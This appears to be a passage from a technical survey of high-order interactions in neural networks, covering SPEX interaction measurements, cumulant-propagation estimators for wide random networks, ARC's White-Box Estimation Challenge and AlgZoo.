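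*State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) shows that the difference also matters in training. Ordinary nonlinear recurrent networks generalised perfectly to longer inputs on parity and counting modulo 3, while the accuracy of Mamba and a transformer fell with length. A new model with a rotating complex-valued memory also lost accuracy, but was 5 to 15 percentage points ahead of those two.

### Training on the intermediate steps

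Step-by-step reasoning can break a large parity into a series of easy ones. To learn the parity of 16 unknown bits out of 100 directly, training must find the right subset among about 1.3 × 10^18. If the training data also contain the parities of pairs of those bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on, each step combines only two values, and the first step has 4,950 possible pairs of input bits.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that without intermediate parities, a one-layer transformer needs many steps to learn parity with any finite-precision gradient method. If the training error includes the intermediate parities and the model receives the correct earlier values at each step, one gradient update is enough. The model can also learn efficiently from its own earlier values if it uses extra data to check them.

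Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had found a similar effect with images. Each input was a set of k pictures of a line, and the label was the parity of the number of lines that sloped a certain way. Networks that also received the slope of each line during training learned much faster than networks that received only the parity, and the difference grew rapidly with k.

Models that write out their steps can still fail on problems longer than those they trained on. In *PAR* (2026), models tracked the arrangement of five objects through a series of swaps. Those that wrote out their steps were perfect at the training lengths but fell to chance at eight times that length. A recurrent design that matches its repetitions to the steps of the task stayed above 95% accuracy at sixteen times the training length, compared with 55.7% for another recurrent model. On a related task with larger language models,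 the best training run of this design remained perfect on sequences of 256 steps, though some other runs failed to generalise.

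## How much do trained networks depend on high-order interactions?

A network may be able to compute a parity of many bits without learning one in ordinary training. Researchers have looked for high-order interactions in language models by masking parts of the input and recording how the output changes. On short movie reviews, single words and pairs of words account for at least 90% of the variation in output. On harder tasks and longer texts, as much as half of the variation remains unexplained and could come from interactions of any order.

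### Low degree before training

Random networks are already close to low-degree functions. Take a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, independent Gaussian weights and n uniform ±1 inputs, and scale its average squared output to 1. The average product of its outputs at two inputs x and y, taken over the random weights, depends only on ρ, the average of xᵢyᵢ over the n positions. It equals

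[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)]/π = 1/π + ρ/2 + ρ²/(2π) + ρ⁴/(24π) + …

For large n, the coefficient of ρᵏ is the expected Fourier weight at degree k. Excluding the constant term, degree 1 has 73% of the variance, degree 2 has 23% and degree 4 has 2%, so only about 1.4% lies above degree 4. Adding a second hidden layer shifts some weight to higher degrees. Degrees 1, 2 and 3 then have 60%, 27% and 6%, and about 7% lies above degree 3.

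This preference matters when more than one function fits the training data. Suppose the target is x₁x₂, but x₁ is +1 in every training example, so x₂ alone fits just as well. If we train only the output weights of the one-hidden-layer network, starting from zero, gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest weights. That fit divides the target between x₂ and x₁x₂ in proportion to their expected squared coefficients in a random network, a ratio of about 155 to 1 for 100 bits. If x₁ is then −1 in a new example, the network outputs about 0.99x₂, although the correct answer is −x₂.

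Training all the layers can change this ratio. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work by Hahn and Rofin and by Abbe, Bengio and colleagues as establishing that transformers compute low-degree functions.

### Which statistics of the data are easiest to learn

Low-order statistics also take fewer examples to learn. The networks that Székely and colleagues trained needed about d² examples to detect a hidden non-Gaussian direction in d-dimensional inputs. The two classes had the same means and covariances, and first differed in their fourth-order cumulants. When one class instead had a larger variance in the hidden direction, the networks needed only a number of examples proportional to d.

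With unlimited computing power, about d examples would be enough for the harder version too, so the extra examples make up for limited computation. A network trained on data with both kinds of signal would probably learn from the covariances first. Székely and colleagues also cite a paper with a similar finding, "Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity" (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2023).

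Detecting cumulants seems to keep getting harder as their order increases. In *Detection Is Harder Than Estimation in Certain Regimes*, Tang, Han and Zhang (2026) give evidence that, once the covariances have been equalised, efficient tests need about p^(m/2) samples in the hardest cases to detect that p variables have nonzero cumulants of order m. For 1,000 variables and ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 samples at order 3, a million at order 4, a billion at order 6 and 10^15 at order 10. The evidence comes from analysing tests that are low-degree polynomials in the data. Special structure can make some cases easier, as it does for noiseless parities.

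### Networks that use higher-order cumulants

Image classifiers rely heavily on statistics above order 2. Székely and colleagues report that when Refinetti and colleagues removed the higher-order cumulants of each class from the CIFAR-10 training images, leaving only the means and covariances, the test accuracy of several deep networks fell by up to 65 percentage points. The result does not show which higher orders matter, and orders 3 and 4 might explain the whole drop.

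Edges are one likely source of such cumulants. Székely and colleagues made artificial one-dimensional images by passing smooth Gaussian noise through a function that pushes most values towards two extremes, which creates sharp boundaries. They trained networks with 100 hidden units to distinguish these images from Gaussian noise with the same means and covariances. Networks whose first-layer weights could change freely learned the task, but with 20 pixels, a network whose first-layer weights barely changed failed even with 20,000 examples.

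The signal in the hidden-direction task is spread across millions of tiny fourth-order cumulants, all determined by one direction. In the main experiment, the fourth cumulant of the inputs along that direction is about −1.65. If there are d = 100 inputs and the direction weights them equally, up to sign, the joint cumulant of any four distinct inputs is only about 0.00017 in size. A hidden parity of four bits instead has one joint cumulant of size 1, and the other groups of four provide no information about where it is.

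### Measuring interactions by masking words

Cumulants of the data describe what a network could learn from, whereas *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) measures how a trained language model combines its inputs. It masks random subsets of the words in a text and records one number from the model for each mask. For a movie review, the number is the model's score for positive sentiment. For a question, it reflects how likely the model is to give its original answer.

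Each word is now a bit, either kept or masked, so the recorded number is a function of n bits with an ordinary Fourier expansion. Its coefficient on a set of words measures their interaction. One example from Kang and colleagues is "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, whereas SPEX identifies the pair as a double negative. Since each negation reverses the meaning, a double negative behaves roughly like a parity of two bits.

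The table shows what percentage of the output's variance over random masks the fitted interactions predict. Kang and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small language model, for the reviews, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for the two question-answering tasks. DROP questions require operations such as adding, counting and sorting facts from a paragraph, and HotpotQA questions combine facts from several articles. A dash means Kang and colleagues did not report a fit of that order, because listing all the interactions takes too much computation for longer texts.

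| Text | Order 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 84 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 75 | 93 | 98 | – | 97 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 68 | 90 | – | – | 93 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 59 | – | – | – | 71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 29 | 53 | – | – | 58 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 44 | – | – | – | 48 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 38 | 63 | 77 | 84 | 87 |
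| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 53 | – | – | – | 63 |

Low-order interactions account for almost all of the variance in a trained network's output on short reviews. For comparison, a random function of 12 bits has only about 19% of its variance at orders 1 to 4.

The Llama model's answers depend more on combinations of sentences. For HotpotQA texts of 8 to 15 sentences, orders 1 to 4 leave 16% of the variance unexplained. The fits used at least 16,000 mask evaluations to estimate fewer than 2,000 coefficients, so the unexplained variance is unlikely to be due to a shortage of data. Most of it probably comes from interactions among five or more sentences.

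For long texts, the unexplained part is much harder to interpret. A 1,500-word review has over a million word pairs, and SPEX kept an average of only 82 coefficients for the longest reviews. The unexplained 29% could come from many weak pairs, a few large groups, or both.

This affects how well we can estimate the model's sensitivity to its input. The average order of the interactions, weighted by their share of the variance, is a counterpart of the average sensitivity that Kozachinskiy and Steifer bound for one-layer transformers. For the short HotpotQA texts, the average order is between about 2.4 and 4, compared with 6 for a random function of 12 bits. For the longest reviews, it would be about 1.4 if all the missing variance came from pairs, but over 200 if it came from groups of 750 words.

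### What a search up to order 5 can miss

SPEX avoids listing every group of words by choosing its masks so that the Fourier coefficients fall into 256 bins. It does this three times with different random assignments. From the masked outputs, it computes the sum of the coefficients in each bin. If one coefficient dominates a bin, SPEX then works out which words it belongs to.

SPEX identifies the words in an interaction by repeating the measurements with chosen words switched between kept and masked. Switching a set of words reverses the sign of a coefficient exactly when an odd number of them belong to its interaction. The signs are therefore parity checks on the unknown group, and a decoder for an error-correcting code uses them to recover the group. SPEX then subtracts that interaction from the other bins and continues. For 100 words, this takes about 31,000 masks, although there are 75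 million possible groups of five words alone.

Kang and colleagues set the error-correcting code in SPEX to correct five errors. Each word in an interaction counts as one error, so SPEX is limited to interactions of at most five words. They chose this limit because most of the interactions had fewer than five words. A list of interactions from SPEX therefore cannot be used to rule out larger ones.

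The percentage of variance explained is a better test. Distinct parities are uncorrelated over random masks, so leaving out an interaction of any order lowers the percentage by exactly that interaction's share of the variance. For the reviews of 32 to 63 words, the interactions that SPEX missed and its estimation errors together account for 7% of the variance, so any parity over many words that it missed must have a small effect.

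Random masking can still understate the importance of an interaction that matters in the full text. Suppose part of the output depends on whether ten particular words are all present, as they are in the original text. A random mask has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of keeping all ten, so this part has a variance of about 0.001, whereas an effect of the same size from a single word has a variance of 0.25.

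Agreement with human judgement gives only limited extra support. In one HotpotQA text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was among the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that these annotations are flat lists. They can confirm that SPEX found relevant sentences, but not that the model combines them in the way the interaction implies.

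### Whether large interactions come with their subsets

A parity has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient, while an AND of three words has coefficients of the same size on all eight subsets of those words. If large interactions among a set of words usually occur alongside large interactions among its subsets, the model is probably computing something closer to an AND than to a parity.

Butler and colleagues tested this on 20 long movie reviews with DistilBERT and 20 captioned images with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They ran SPEX until it explained more than 90% of the variance, then took the k interactions with the largest coefficients. For each interaction, they removed one member at a time and calculated how often the smaller group was also among those k. The average was consistently above 80%.

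That figure alone is weak evidence, because removing the only member of a single-word interaction leaves the empty set, which is nearly always on the list. For example, a list of the empty set, 79 single words and 20 pairs would score 80% even if none of the words in the pairs appeared separately. Butler and colleagues' other measure is more convincing. It is the share of interactions that one can build up one member at a time without leaving the list, and it was close to 100%. The example list would score only 80% on this measure too.

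ProxySPEX uses this pattern to reduce the number of masks. It fits many small decision trees to the model's masked outputs and extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees. On the sentiment and image tasks, its predictions were as accurate as those of SPEX with about a tenth as many model runs, and about 200 coefficients were enough.

Decision trees are badly suited to finding a pure parity. A tree splits the data on one word at a time, and for a parity of five words, no split helps until the tree has already split on the other four. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness on an artificial function made from ten random groups of five. Good results from ProxySPEX therefore suggest that subsets of the high-order interactions were present, but we cannot tell from a poor fit what is there instead.

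### Later measurements

*Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) found similar results when it used SPEX, with interactions of up to five positions, to study scores for generated proteins, such as a measure of stability. A relatively small number of coefficients was enough to predict the scores well, and low-order interactions accounted for most of the variance.

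*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which also fits trees but calculates interaction scores directly from them. ProxySPEX first discards small Fourier coefficients, keeping enough to cover 95% of the total squared size. ProxySHAP avoids that loss, but it still depends on the trees finding the interactions.

Other researchers define interactions by the joint presence of words. For two words, the interaction is the output with both, minus the outputs with each one alone, plus the output with neither. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) notes that these interactions add up exactly to the model's output, and that only a small fraction of them have a significant effect. This sparsity, if it holds for the words that were masked, is evidence against large parities, because a parity of ten words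 has a nonzero interaction on all 1,024 subsets of those words.

According to *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), the theorem behind the sparsity claim requires that interactions above some order have no effect. The theorem therefore assumes that very large parities are absent, so it cannot be used to show that trained networks lack them. Sparsity alone would not rule them out either, because a parity of 100 words has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient.

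### Tasks that require high orders

The low orders in these measurements partly reflect the tasks. The sentiment of a movie review rarely depends on whether it has an odd or even number of negations, but a checksum depends on every digit. To check a 16-digit payment card number, for example, one doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total must be divisible by 10. If the first 15 digits are random, then, as with even-parity bits, no smaller group of digits shows whether the number is valid. A model must therefore combine all 16 digits to check card numbers reliably.

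Modular addition and state tracking, which networks can learn in suitable settings, also require combining inputs that are uninformative on their own. A language model that writes out intermediate results can spread such a dependence over many small steps. The HotpotQA and DROP prompts asked for answers "as short as possible", so these measurements provide little evidence about interactions that build up over many written steps.

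Both models in the table are also small compared with current language models. A more capable model might rely on higher orders because it solves tasks that require them, or it might ignore more irrelevant combinations. We cannot tell from the measurements on DistilBERT and the small Llama model which effect is larger.

### From words to activations

Even a complete list of interactions among words would not determine which cumulants an estimator needs. Masking the inputs of the two-route parity circuit would reveal no interactions, because the output is always 1, yet covariance propagation gets the average output wrong. Mean propagation computes the average of a parity of independent inputs exactly, although that parity is a single interaction of the highest order.

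Butler and colleagues studied the internal computation more directly by switching off attention heads in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They took three layers at a time, 96 heads in total, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions for 5,000 random subsets of the heads. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in the later layers, particularly interactions between heads in the same layer. The effect of removing one head therefore depends on which others remain, but the experiment did not measure how the heads' outputs vary together when all of them are working, which is what a cumulant describes.

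A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, and *PolySAE* (2026) adds products of two or three features. For instance, the product of a "coffee" feature and a "star" feature corresponds to text about Starbucks. The strength of these learned interactions had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the features occurred together, which is a second-order statistic. So even at order 2, we can infer little about how features are correlated from the fact that they interact.

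One could instead record the activations and estimate their cumulants directly, but the sample sizes that Tang and colleagues derive would apply here too. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, detecting cumulants in the hardest cases would take about 17 million samples at order 4 and 69 billion at order 6. Unless researchers have some idea of which neurons to examine, failing to find high-order cumulants would be weak evidence that the network has none.

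## How well do truncated estimators work on random and trained networks?

Truncated estimators have worked best on untrained networks. For wide networks with random weights, Wu and colleagues prove that tracking low-order cumulants can be more efficient than sampling, and their experiments confirm this for networks with a few layers. The proof does not account for the structure that training gives the weights. Among trained networks, ARC has matched sampling only on those with at most 32 parameters.

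### Passing cumulants through a wide network

Wu and colleagues study fully connected networks with n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each. Every weight is an independent Gaussian with variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The algorithm receives the weights of one network, and they average the algorithm's squared error over many such networks.

Each input has variance 1 and all its other cumulants are 0. The algorithm propagates the cumulants up to order K through the network, in two steps per layer.

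Multiplying by the weights makes each neuron's input a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. As at the sum gates of a circuit, computing the cumulants of these inputs uses only output cumulants of the same order, so this step adds no new error.

**Applying the activation function.** For each neuron, the algorithm expands the activation function in Hermite polynomials, using a Gaussian with that neuron's estimated mean and variance. A formula then gives each cumulant of the neurons' outputs as a sum of products of Hermite coefficients and cumulants of their inputs. The sum is infinite for ReLU, and the algorithm keeps only the leading terms.

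For example, if two neurons have standard Gaussian inputs with covariance ρ, the covariance of their ReLU outputs is

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

With K = 2, the algorithm keeps only the ρ/4 term. At width 256, ρ is typically around 1/16 for two different neurons, and the omitted terms make up about 2% of the total. The variance of a single neuron's output is the same series at ρ = 1, where ρ/4 gives 0.25 but the true value is 0.34.

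That second error does not depend on the network's width, so Wu and colleagues handle repeated neurons separately. They also expand powers of the activation function. For K = 2, this gives the exact variance of each output if its input is Gaussian. For larger K, it gives cumulants such as κ(A₁², A₂), where A₁ and A₂ are the outputs of two neurons, and the algorithm uses these to calculate κ(A₁, A₁, A₂).

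If K is odd, the algorithm also tracks a single number from order K + 1. For K = 1, this number is the layer's total variance. The algorithm needs it because a ReLU unit's average output depends on how widely its input varies as well as on the input's mean.

Without these two adjustments, the mean squared error stopped falling as the networks became wider, and the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling at width 256.

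### Why random weights keep the high orders small

Suppose the inputs to a layer are Gaussian and the covariance between any two different neurons is around 1/√n. Every term in the joint cumulant of k different neurons' outputs is a product of covariances that links all k neurons. Linking k neurons takes at least k − 1 covariances, so the cumulant shrinks at least as fast as n^(−(k−1)/2). At width n = 256, this factor is 1/16 for two neurons, 1/256 for three and 1/4,096 for four.

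With random weights, the combined effect of the omitted cumulants is about as large as one of them, n^(−K/2), even though there are far more cumulants at high orders. The cumulant of order K + 1 of a neuron in the next layer is a sum of about n^(K+1) cumulants from the current layer, each multiplied by K + 1 weights of size around 1/√n. The terms have random signs, so their sum grows only as the square root of their number, n^((K+1)/2). The weights contribute a factor of n^(−(K+1)/2), which cancels this growth. The square of the total effect is therefore about 1/n^K.

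This argument fails for terms in which every neuron appears twice. Their weights are squared, so they are all positive and cannot cancel. The extra number that the algorithm tracks for odd K accounts for the average of these terms.

Wu and colleagues measured the same 1/n^K decline in networks with four hidden layers once the width was large enough. In narrow networks, raising K sometimes made the estimate worse.

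### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about the limit of large width n. Both assume a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions (which excludes ReLU), and a permitted mean squared error ε² that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n.

- The basic algorithm reaches a mean squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n²/ε²), the same as sampling.
- If ε² is at most of order 1/n², a version that stores the high-order cumulants in a compressed form takes time O(n/ε²), which is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

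The basic algorithm can do better than its theorem guarantees, because the theorem must hold for the least favourable tolerance. With K = 2, the algorithm takes about as long as n runs of the network and has an error around 1/n², whereas n samples give an error around 1/n. A slightly stricter tolerance requires K = 3, and the basic algorithm then takes about as long as n² runs. Sampling also needs about n² runs at that tolerance, so the basic algorithm loses its advantage. The compressed version keeps the advantage because it computes K = 3 in about the time of n runs.

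The bounds apply to the average error over random weights, so the estimate can still be badly wrong for rare weights, such as those of a parity network. They also omit constant factors that depend on the depth. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to general activation functions. They conjecture that the error, relative to the output variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. The error from sampling does not depend on L in this way.

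### Experiments at width 256

The experiments used ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256. Wu and colleagues compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples and measured computation by counting arithmetic operations.

At width 256 with two hidden layers, the compressed versions had around 1,000 times less error than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, they had around 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4. For comparison, choosing evenly spread inputs instead of random ones reduced sampling's error by a factor of 1 to 10.

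The error grew roughly as L^K in the deeper networks. If that rule held from two layers to eight, the error would rise by a factor of 4 for K = 1 and 256 for K = 4. This may explain why the highest order was the first to fall behind.

Counting operations makes the algorithm look faster than it currently is. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because its code is not optimised.

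The algorithm had a larger advantage on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3, so the average output was a small probability. On networks with four hidden layers, the algorithm with K = 3 took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Sampling does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error was still under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that.

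### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC set up a public contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, to find better estimators for random ReLU networks. Contestants could use any method, including sampling. ARC said its own methods break down as networks get deeper, but that it strongly expected the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling.

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) describes networks four times as deep as those in the warm-up round. In every round, the computing budget is enough to run the network on about 65,000 random inputs, which would give a relative error of 1/65,000. The last column of the table shows Wu and colleagues' conjectured bound for K = 3 without its unknown constant.

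| Round | Width n | Layers L | L/n | (L/n)³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 1/32,768 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 1/512 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 1/262,144 |

*Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (AIcrowd, 2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance. They were still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries at the time of the announcement, and Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026.

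Participants have published more detailed, self-reported results. *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues' algorithm with K = 3 had a mean squared error of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ at depth 4 but 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ at depth 32. Judging by the contest's reference score for plain sampling, about 500 random inputs would give a similar error at depth 32. That matches the 1/512 in the table, but the agreement could be a coincidence because the constant is unknown. With K = 4, the algorithm still improved at depth 4 but took too much computation at depth 32.

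The participant attributes the failure to small errors that accumulate over 32 layers, because an error in a neuron's estimated mean passes to the next layer at nearly full size. In an experiment with eight layers, adding a fourth-order term made a single step about 50 times more accurate but changed the final error by less than 1%.

Henry's *Phase 1 write-up* (2026), produced with the help of an AI model, supports this explanation. When he supplied the true means and covariances of the previous layer, one step of covariance propagation had an error of 1.16 × 10⁻⁶, below that of his strong sampling estimator. Propagating through the whole network gave an error 52 times as large. Adding accurate higher-order corrections at each step made the final result worse, because the errors of successive layers had partly cancelled each other.

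Henry also measured the effective number of independent directions in which the neurons' inputs vary, which fell from 128 to 5.2 over the 32 layers. If the neurons have equal variances, the typical correlation between two of them rises from about 1/16 to about 0.43. The high-order terms are small only when these correlations are weak, so the terms do not stay small in a network this deep and narrow, even with random weights.

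Low-order statistics can still help sampling. The participant behind the K = 3 test ran the network on random inputs and compared the average activations in layer 6 with means computed from the weights. The difference shows how unrepresentative the sampled inputs are, and a regression uses it to correct the final average. The computed means only need to be accurate for the first few layers. The full method, which also averages in a direct estimate from the weights, scored about twice as well as plain sampling.

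Another entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), did better without cumulants. It reports a score 4.2 times better than plain sampling on 50 public networks. It runs the network on a fixed set of inputs, chosen so that the average of any polynomial up to degree 5 over those inputs exactly equals its average over a sphere. It also uses faster matrix multiplication.

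These write-ups may not represent the strongest entries. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a participant who checked 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored better than his own, and nearly all of those had no published explanation. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) also favour methods that do not rely heavily on sampling, which gives people who use such methods more reason to publish.

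### Products of random functions

Low-degree approximations also work on some random problems that do not involve neural networks. In one problem from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, we choose k random halfspaces whose boundaries pass through the centre of a sphere in n dimensions, and estimate the probability that a random point on the sphere lies in all of them.

The algorithm starts with the constant function 1 and multiplies in one halfspace at a time, represented by a function that is 1 inside the halfspace and 0 outside. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with the closest polynomial of degree d. At the end, it calculates the polynomial's average exactly. The degree d is the largest whole number for which n^d is at most 1/ε², the number of samples that sampling would use.

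ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains which information the algorithm can discard. An error in the running product matters only if it correlates with the remaining factors. Those factors are random and have no preferred direction, so their degree d + 1 part is spread over about n^(d+1) independent polynomials. The squared correlation with any one of these polynomials is about 1/n^(d+1), which is less than ε².

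ARC uses the same approach for random k-CNFs, which are ANDs of many clauses, where each clause is an OR of k variables, some of them negated. For random halfspaces and random 3-CNFs, the algorithms match or outperform sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

The permanent of a random n × n matrix with entries of +1 and −1 is even easier to estimate. The permanent sums the products from every way of picking one entry from each row and column. Each product is a parity of n random signs, and different products are uncorrelated over random matrices, so the average of all n! products has mean 0 and variance 1/n!. For a 20 × 20 matrix, an estimate of 0 is as accurate as an average over about 2.4 × 10^18 sampled products. Every term has the highest possible degree for this problem, but ignoring them all does little harm because they mostly cancel. The problem is harder when the entries are 0 and 1,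 and ARC's method then lags further behind sampling.

### Training with the estimates

Training makes the weights depend on the task, so errors that cancel in a random network may add up in a trained one. One way to test this is to use the estimates for training. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. At each step, they used the weights of both networks to estimate the average difference between the two, and adjusted the smaller network to reduce it.

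The smaller network learned well, but slightly less efficiently than it did with SGD using similar computation per step. Wu and colleagues suggest that the estimates may become less reliable as the weights move away from their random starting values. The target was a random network, so the experiment does not show what would happen on a task with strong high-order structure.

Wu and colleagues also cite Fischer and colleagues (2022), who used covariance propagation to train small models on data such as the MNIST images of handwritten digits. Second-order statistics can therefore be enough to train a useful classifier. But training with these estimates may favour networks on which the estimates work, so this result is weaker evidence that they work on networks trained in the usual way.

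### A freely chosen second layer

Problems can arise even if every layer of weights except the last is random. ARC considers a network with one very wide hidden layer, random first-layer weights and arbitrary second-layer weights, followed by a final activation function. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work here, because for the worst choice of second-layer weights, the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones.

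With random weights, n^(K+1) terms of random sign add up to only about n^((K+1)/2) times the size of one term. If the weights gave all the terms the same sign, the sum would be n^((K+1)/2) times larger, which is a factor of 65,536 for K = 3 and width n = 256.

The second layer can also remove the low-degree terms on which the estimate relies. In a network with 20 inputs and 1,000 hidden ReLU units, each with a first-layer weight vector of length 1, we can choose second-layer weights that make the weighted sum of the hidden units uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree at most 2. These polynomials form a 231-dimensional space, so the second-layer weights must satisfy 231 linear conditions, which leaves at least 769 dimensions of choices. A ReLU unit without a bias has no part of degree 3, so everything left in the weighted sum has degree 4 or higher.

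Wu and colleagues' algorithm with K = 2 computes each unit's variance almost perfectly here, but keeps only the linear part, ρ/4, of the covariance between different units. In the true variance of the weighted sum, the quadratic parts of the variances and covariances cancel. The estimate leaves out the quadratic parts of the covariances, so those of the variances remain. For a typical choice of these second-layer weights, the estimate is nearly ten times the true value. With random second-layer weights, the estimate is usually correct to within a few percent.

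In this example we could fix the variance by computing every covariance exactly, since the inputs to the hidden units are Gaussian. But the average after the final activation function also depends on higher cumulants of the weighted sum. A wider hidden layer allows more cancellation. With 10,627 or more hidden units, the second layer can remove everything up to degree 4.

Training would not necessarily produce such weights. Second-layer weights trained on a target with mostly low-degree terms should preserve those terms, and cumulant propagation might then work well. ARC wants an estimator that works for any target, including those with only high-degree terms. Its proposed method, which was still incomplete in 2025, calculates the cumulants of the weighted sum from tensors of coefficients that the estimator receives as advice.

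### Small trained networks in AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, small enough for researchers to try to explain them completely. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent ReLU networks that read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest. The aim is to use a network's weights to estimate its accuracy on random Gaussian sequences, with no more error than sampling would have with the same computation.

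| Parameters | Sequence length | Accuracy | ARC's estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Much more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly equal |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate |

The smallest network compares two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and should choose the smaller one. The difference between its two output scores is piecewise linear, so the plane of inputs divides into a few wedges, each with a linear formula. ARC checked the wedges one by one. In all but two, the network is always right. In the other two, the score difference is almost proportional to x₀ − x₁, with coefficients that agree to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network is therefore wrong only in thin slivers next to the line x₀ = x₁, which cover about 1/13,000 of the plane by angle. This fraction is very close to the measured error rate, and sampling would have needed tens of thousands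 of runs to be as precise.

The number of linear regions grows exponentially with sequence length. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the number of checks by treating approximately symmetric regions as equivalent, but this is not feasible for the 432-parameter network.

ARC partly explained how the larger network works. One neuron approximately tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent one, and several others compute the maximum with a different number left out. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. However, most of the trained network's other neurons have dense connections that ARC could not explain, and the approximation errors add up, so ARC has no competitive estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

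Sampling is highly competitive even for such a small network. Running the network once takes about 3,000 multiplications, so testing it on 10,000 random sequences takes about 30 million and gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

ARC's estimates for AlgZoo come from analysing linear regions instead of tracking cumulants, so their failure on the largest of the three networks is not a direct test of truncation. The theory for wide random networks also does not apply to that network, because it has only 16 hidden neurons and uses the same weights at every step of the sequence. ARC expects shared weights to make estimation much harder even when they are random, because recurrent networks can develop structure that is very unlikely in networks with independent random layers.

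When ARC announced the White-Box Estimation Challenge in 2026, it still described good estimates for trained networks as a challenge "even for tiny models". It plans to start from an estimate for the random initial weights and update it after each training step. In a 2026 overview of its research, ARC presents estimation for trained models as a goal it has not yet reached.

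## What could an estimator track instead?

Truncating at order K works for random weights because the cumulants shrink as the order rises. A hidden parity has one large cumulant of high order, and all its lower-order cumulants are zero, so an estimator meant to handle parities needs a different rule for which statistics to track.

### A short list of chosen cumulants

The simplest alternative is to keep a few cumulants of any order and set all the others to zero. For circuits of logic gates, Christiano and colleagues suggest tracking "particular large parities" that matter for the circuit's behaviour. Their algorithm for arithmetic circuits takes a list of cumulants as advice. It computes them with the usual update rules, starting from the earliest nodes, and uses zero for any cumulant not on the list.

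Eleven cumulants are enough for the two-route circuit, which computes x₁x₂x₃x₄ once as p = ab and once as p′ = cd, then multiplies the results.

| Cumulant on the list | What the update rule gives | Value |
|---|---|---|
| κ(xᵢ, xᵢ) for each of the four inputs | The variance of the input | 1 |
| κ(x₁, x₂, a) | κ(x₁, x₁)κ(x₂, x₂) | 1 |
| κ(x₃, x₄, b) | κ(x₃, x₃)κ(x₄, x₄) | 1 |
| κ(x₂, x₄, a, b, c) | κ(x₁, x₂, a)κ(x₃, x₄, b) | 1 |
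| κ(a, b, c, d) | κ(x₂, x₄, a, b, c) | 1 |
| κ(c, d, p) | κ(a, b, c, d) | 1 |
| κ(p, p′) | κ(c, d, p) | 1 |
| κ(pp′), the mean of the output | κ(p, p′) | 1 |

The circuit has eleven nodes and therefore 4,367 cumulants up to order 5, about 400 times as many as the list contains. But if we remove any one entry from the list, the chain breaks and the estimate goes back to 0.

Christiano and colleagues put the running time at roughly the square of the list's length. They note that a short list can reduce the time from exponential to polynomial for cumulants of very high order. They do not claim that the method is powerful enough for realistic problems.

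Leaving out low-order cumulants can also create new errors, such as the negative estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² when one covariance is missing. Christiano and colleagues can quickly compute maximum-entropy guesses for missing covariances when the tracked pairs connect the variables in a chain or a tree, but they do not know how to extend this to other patterns.

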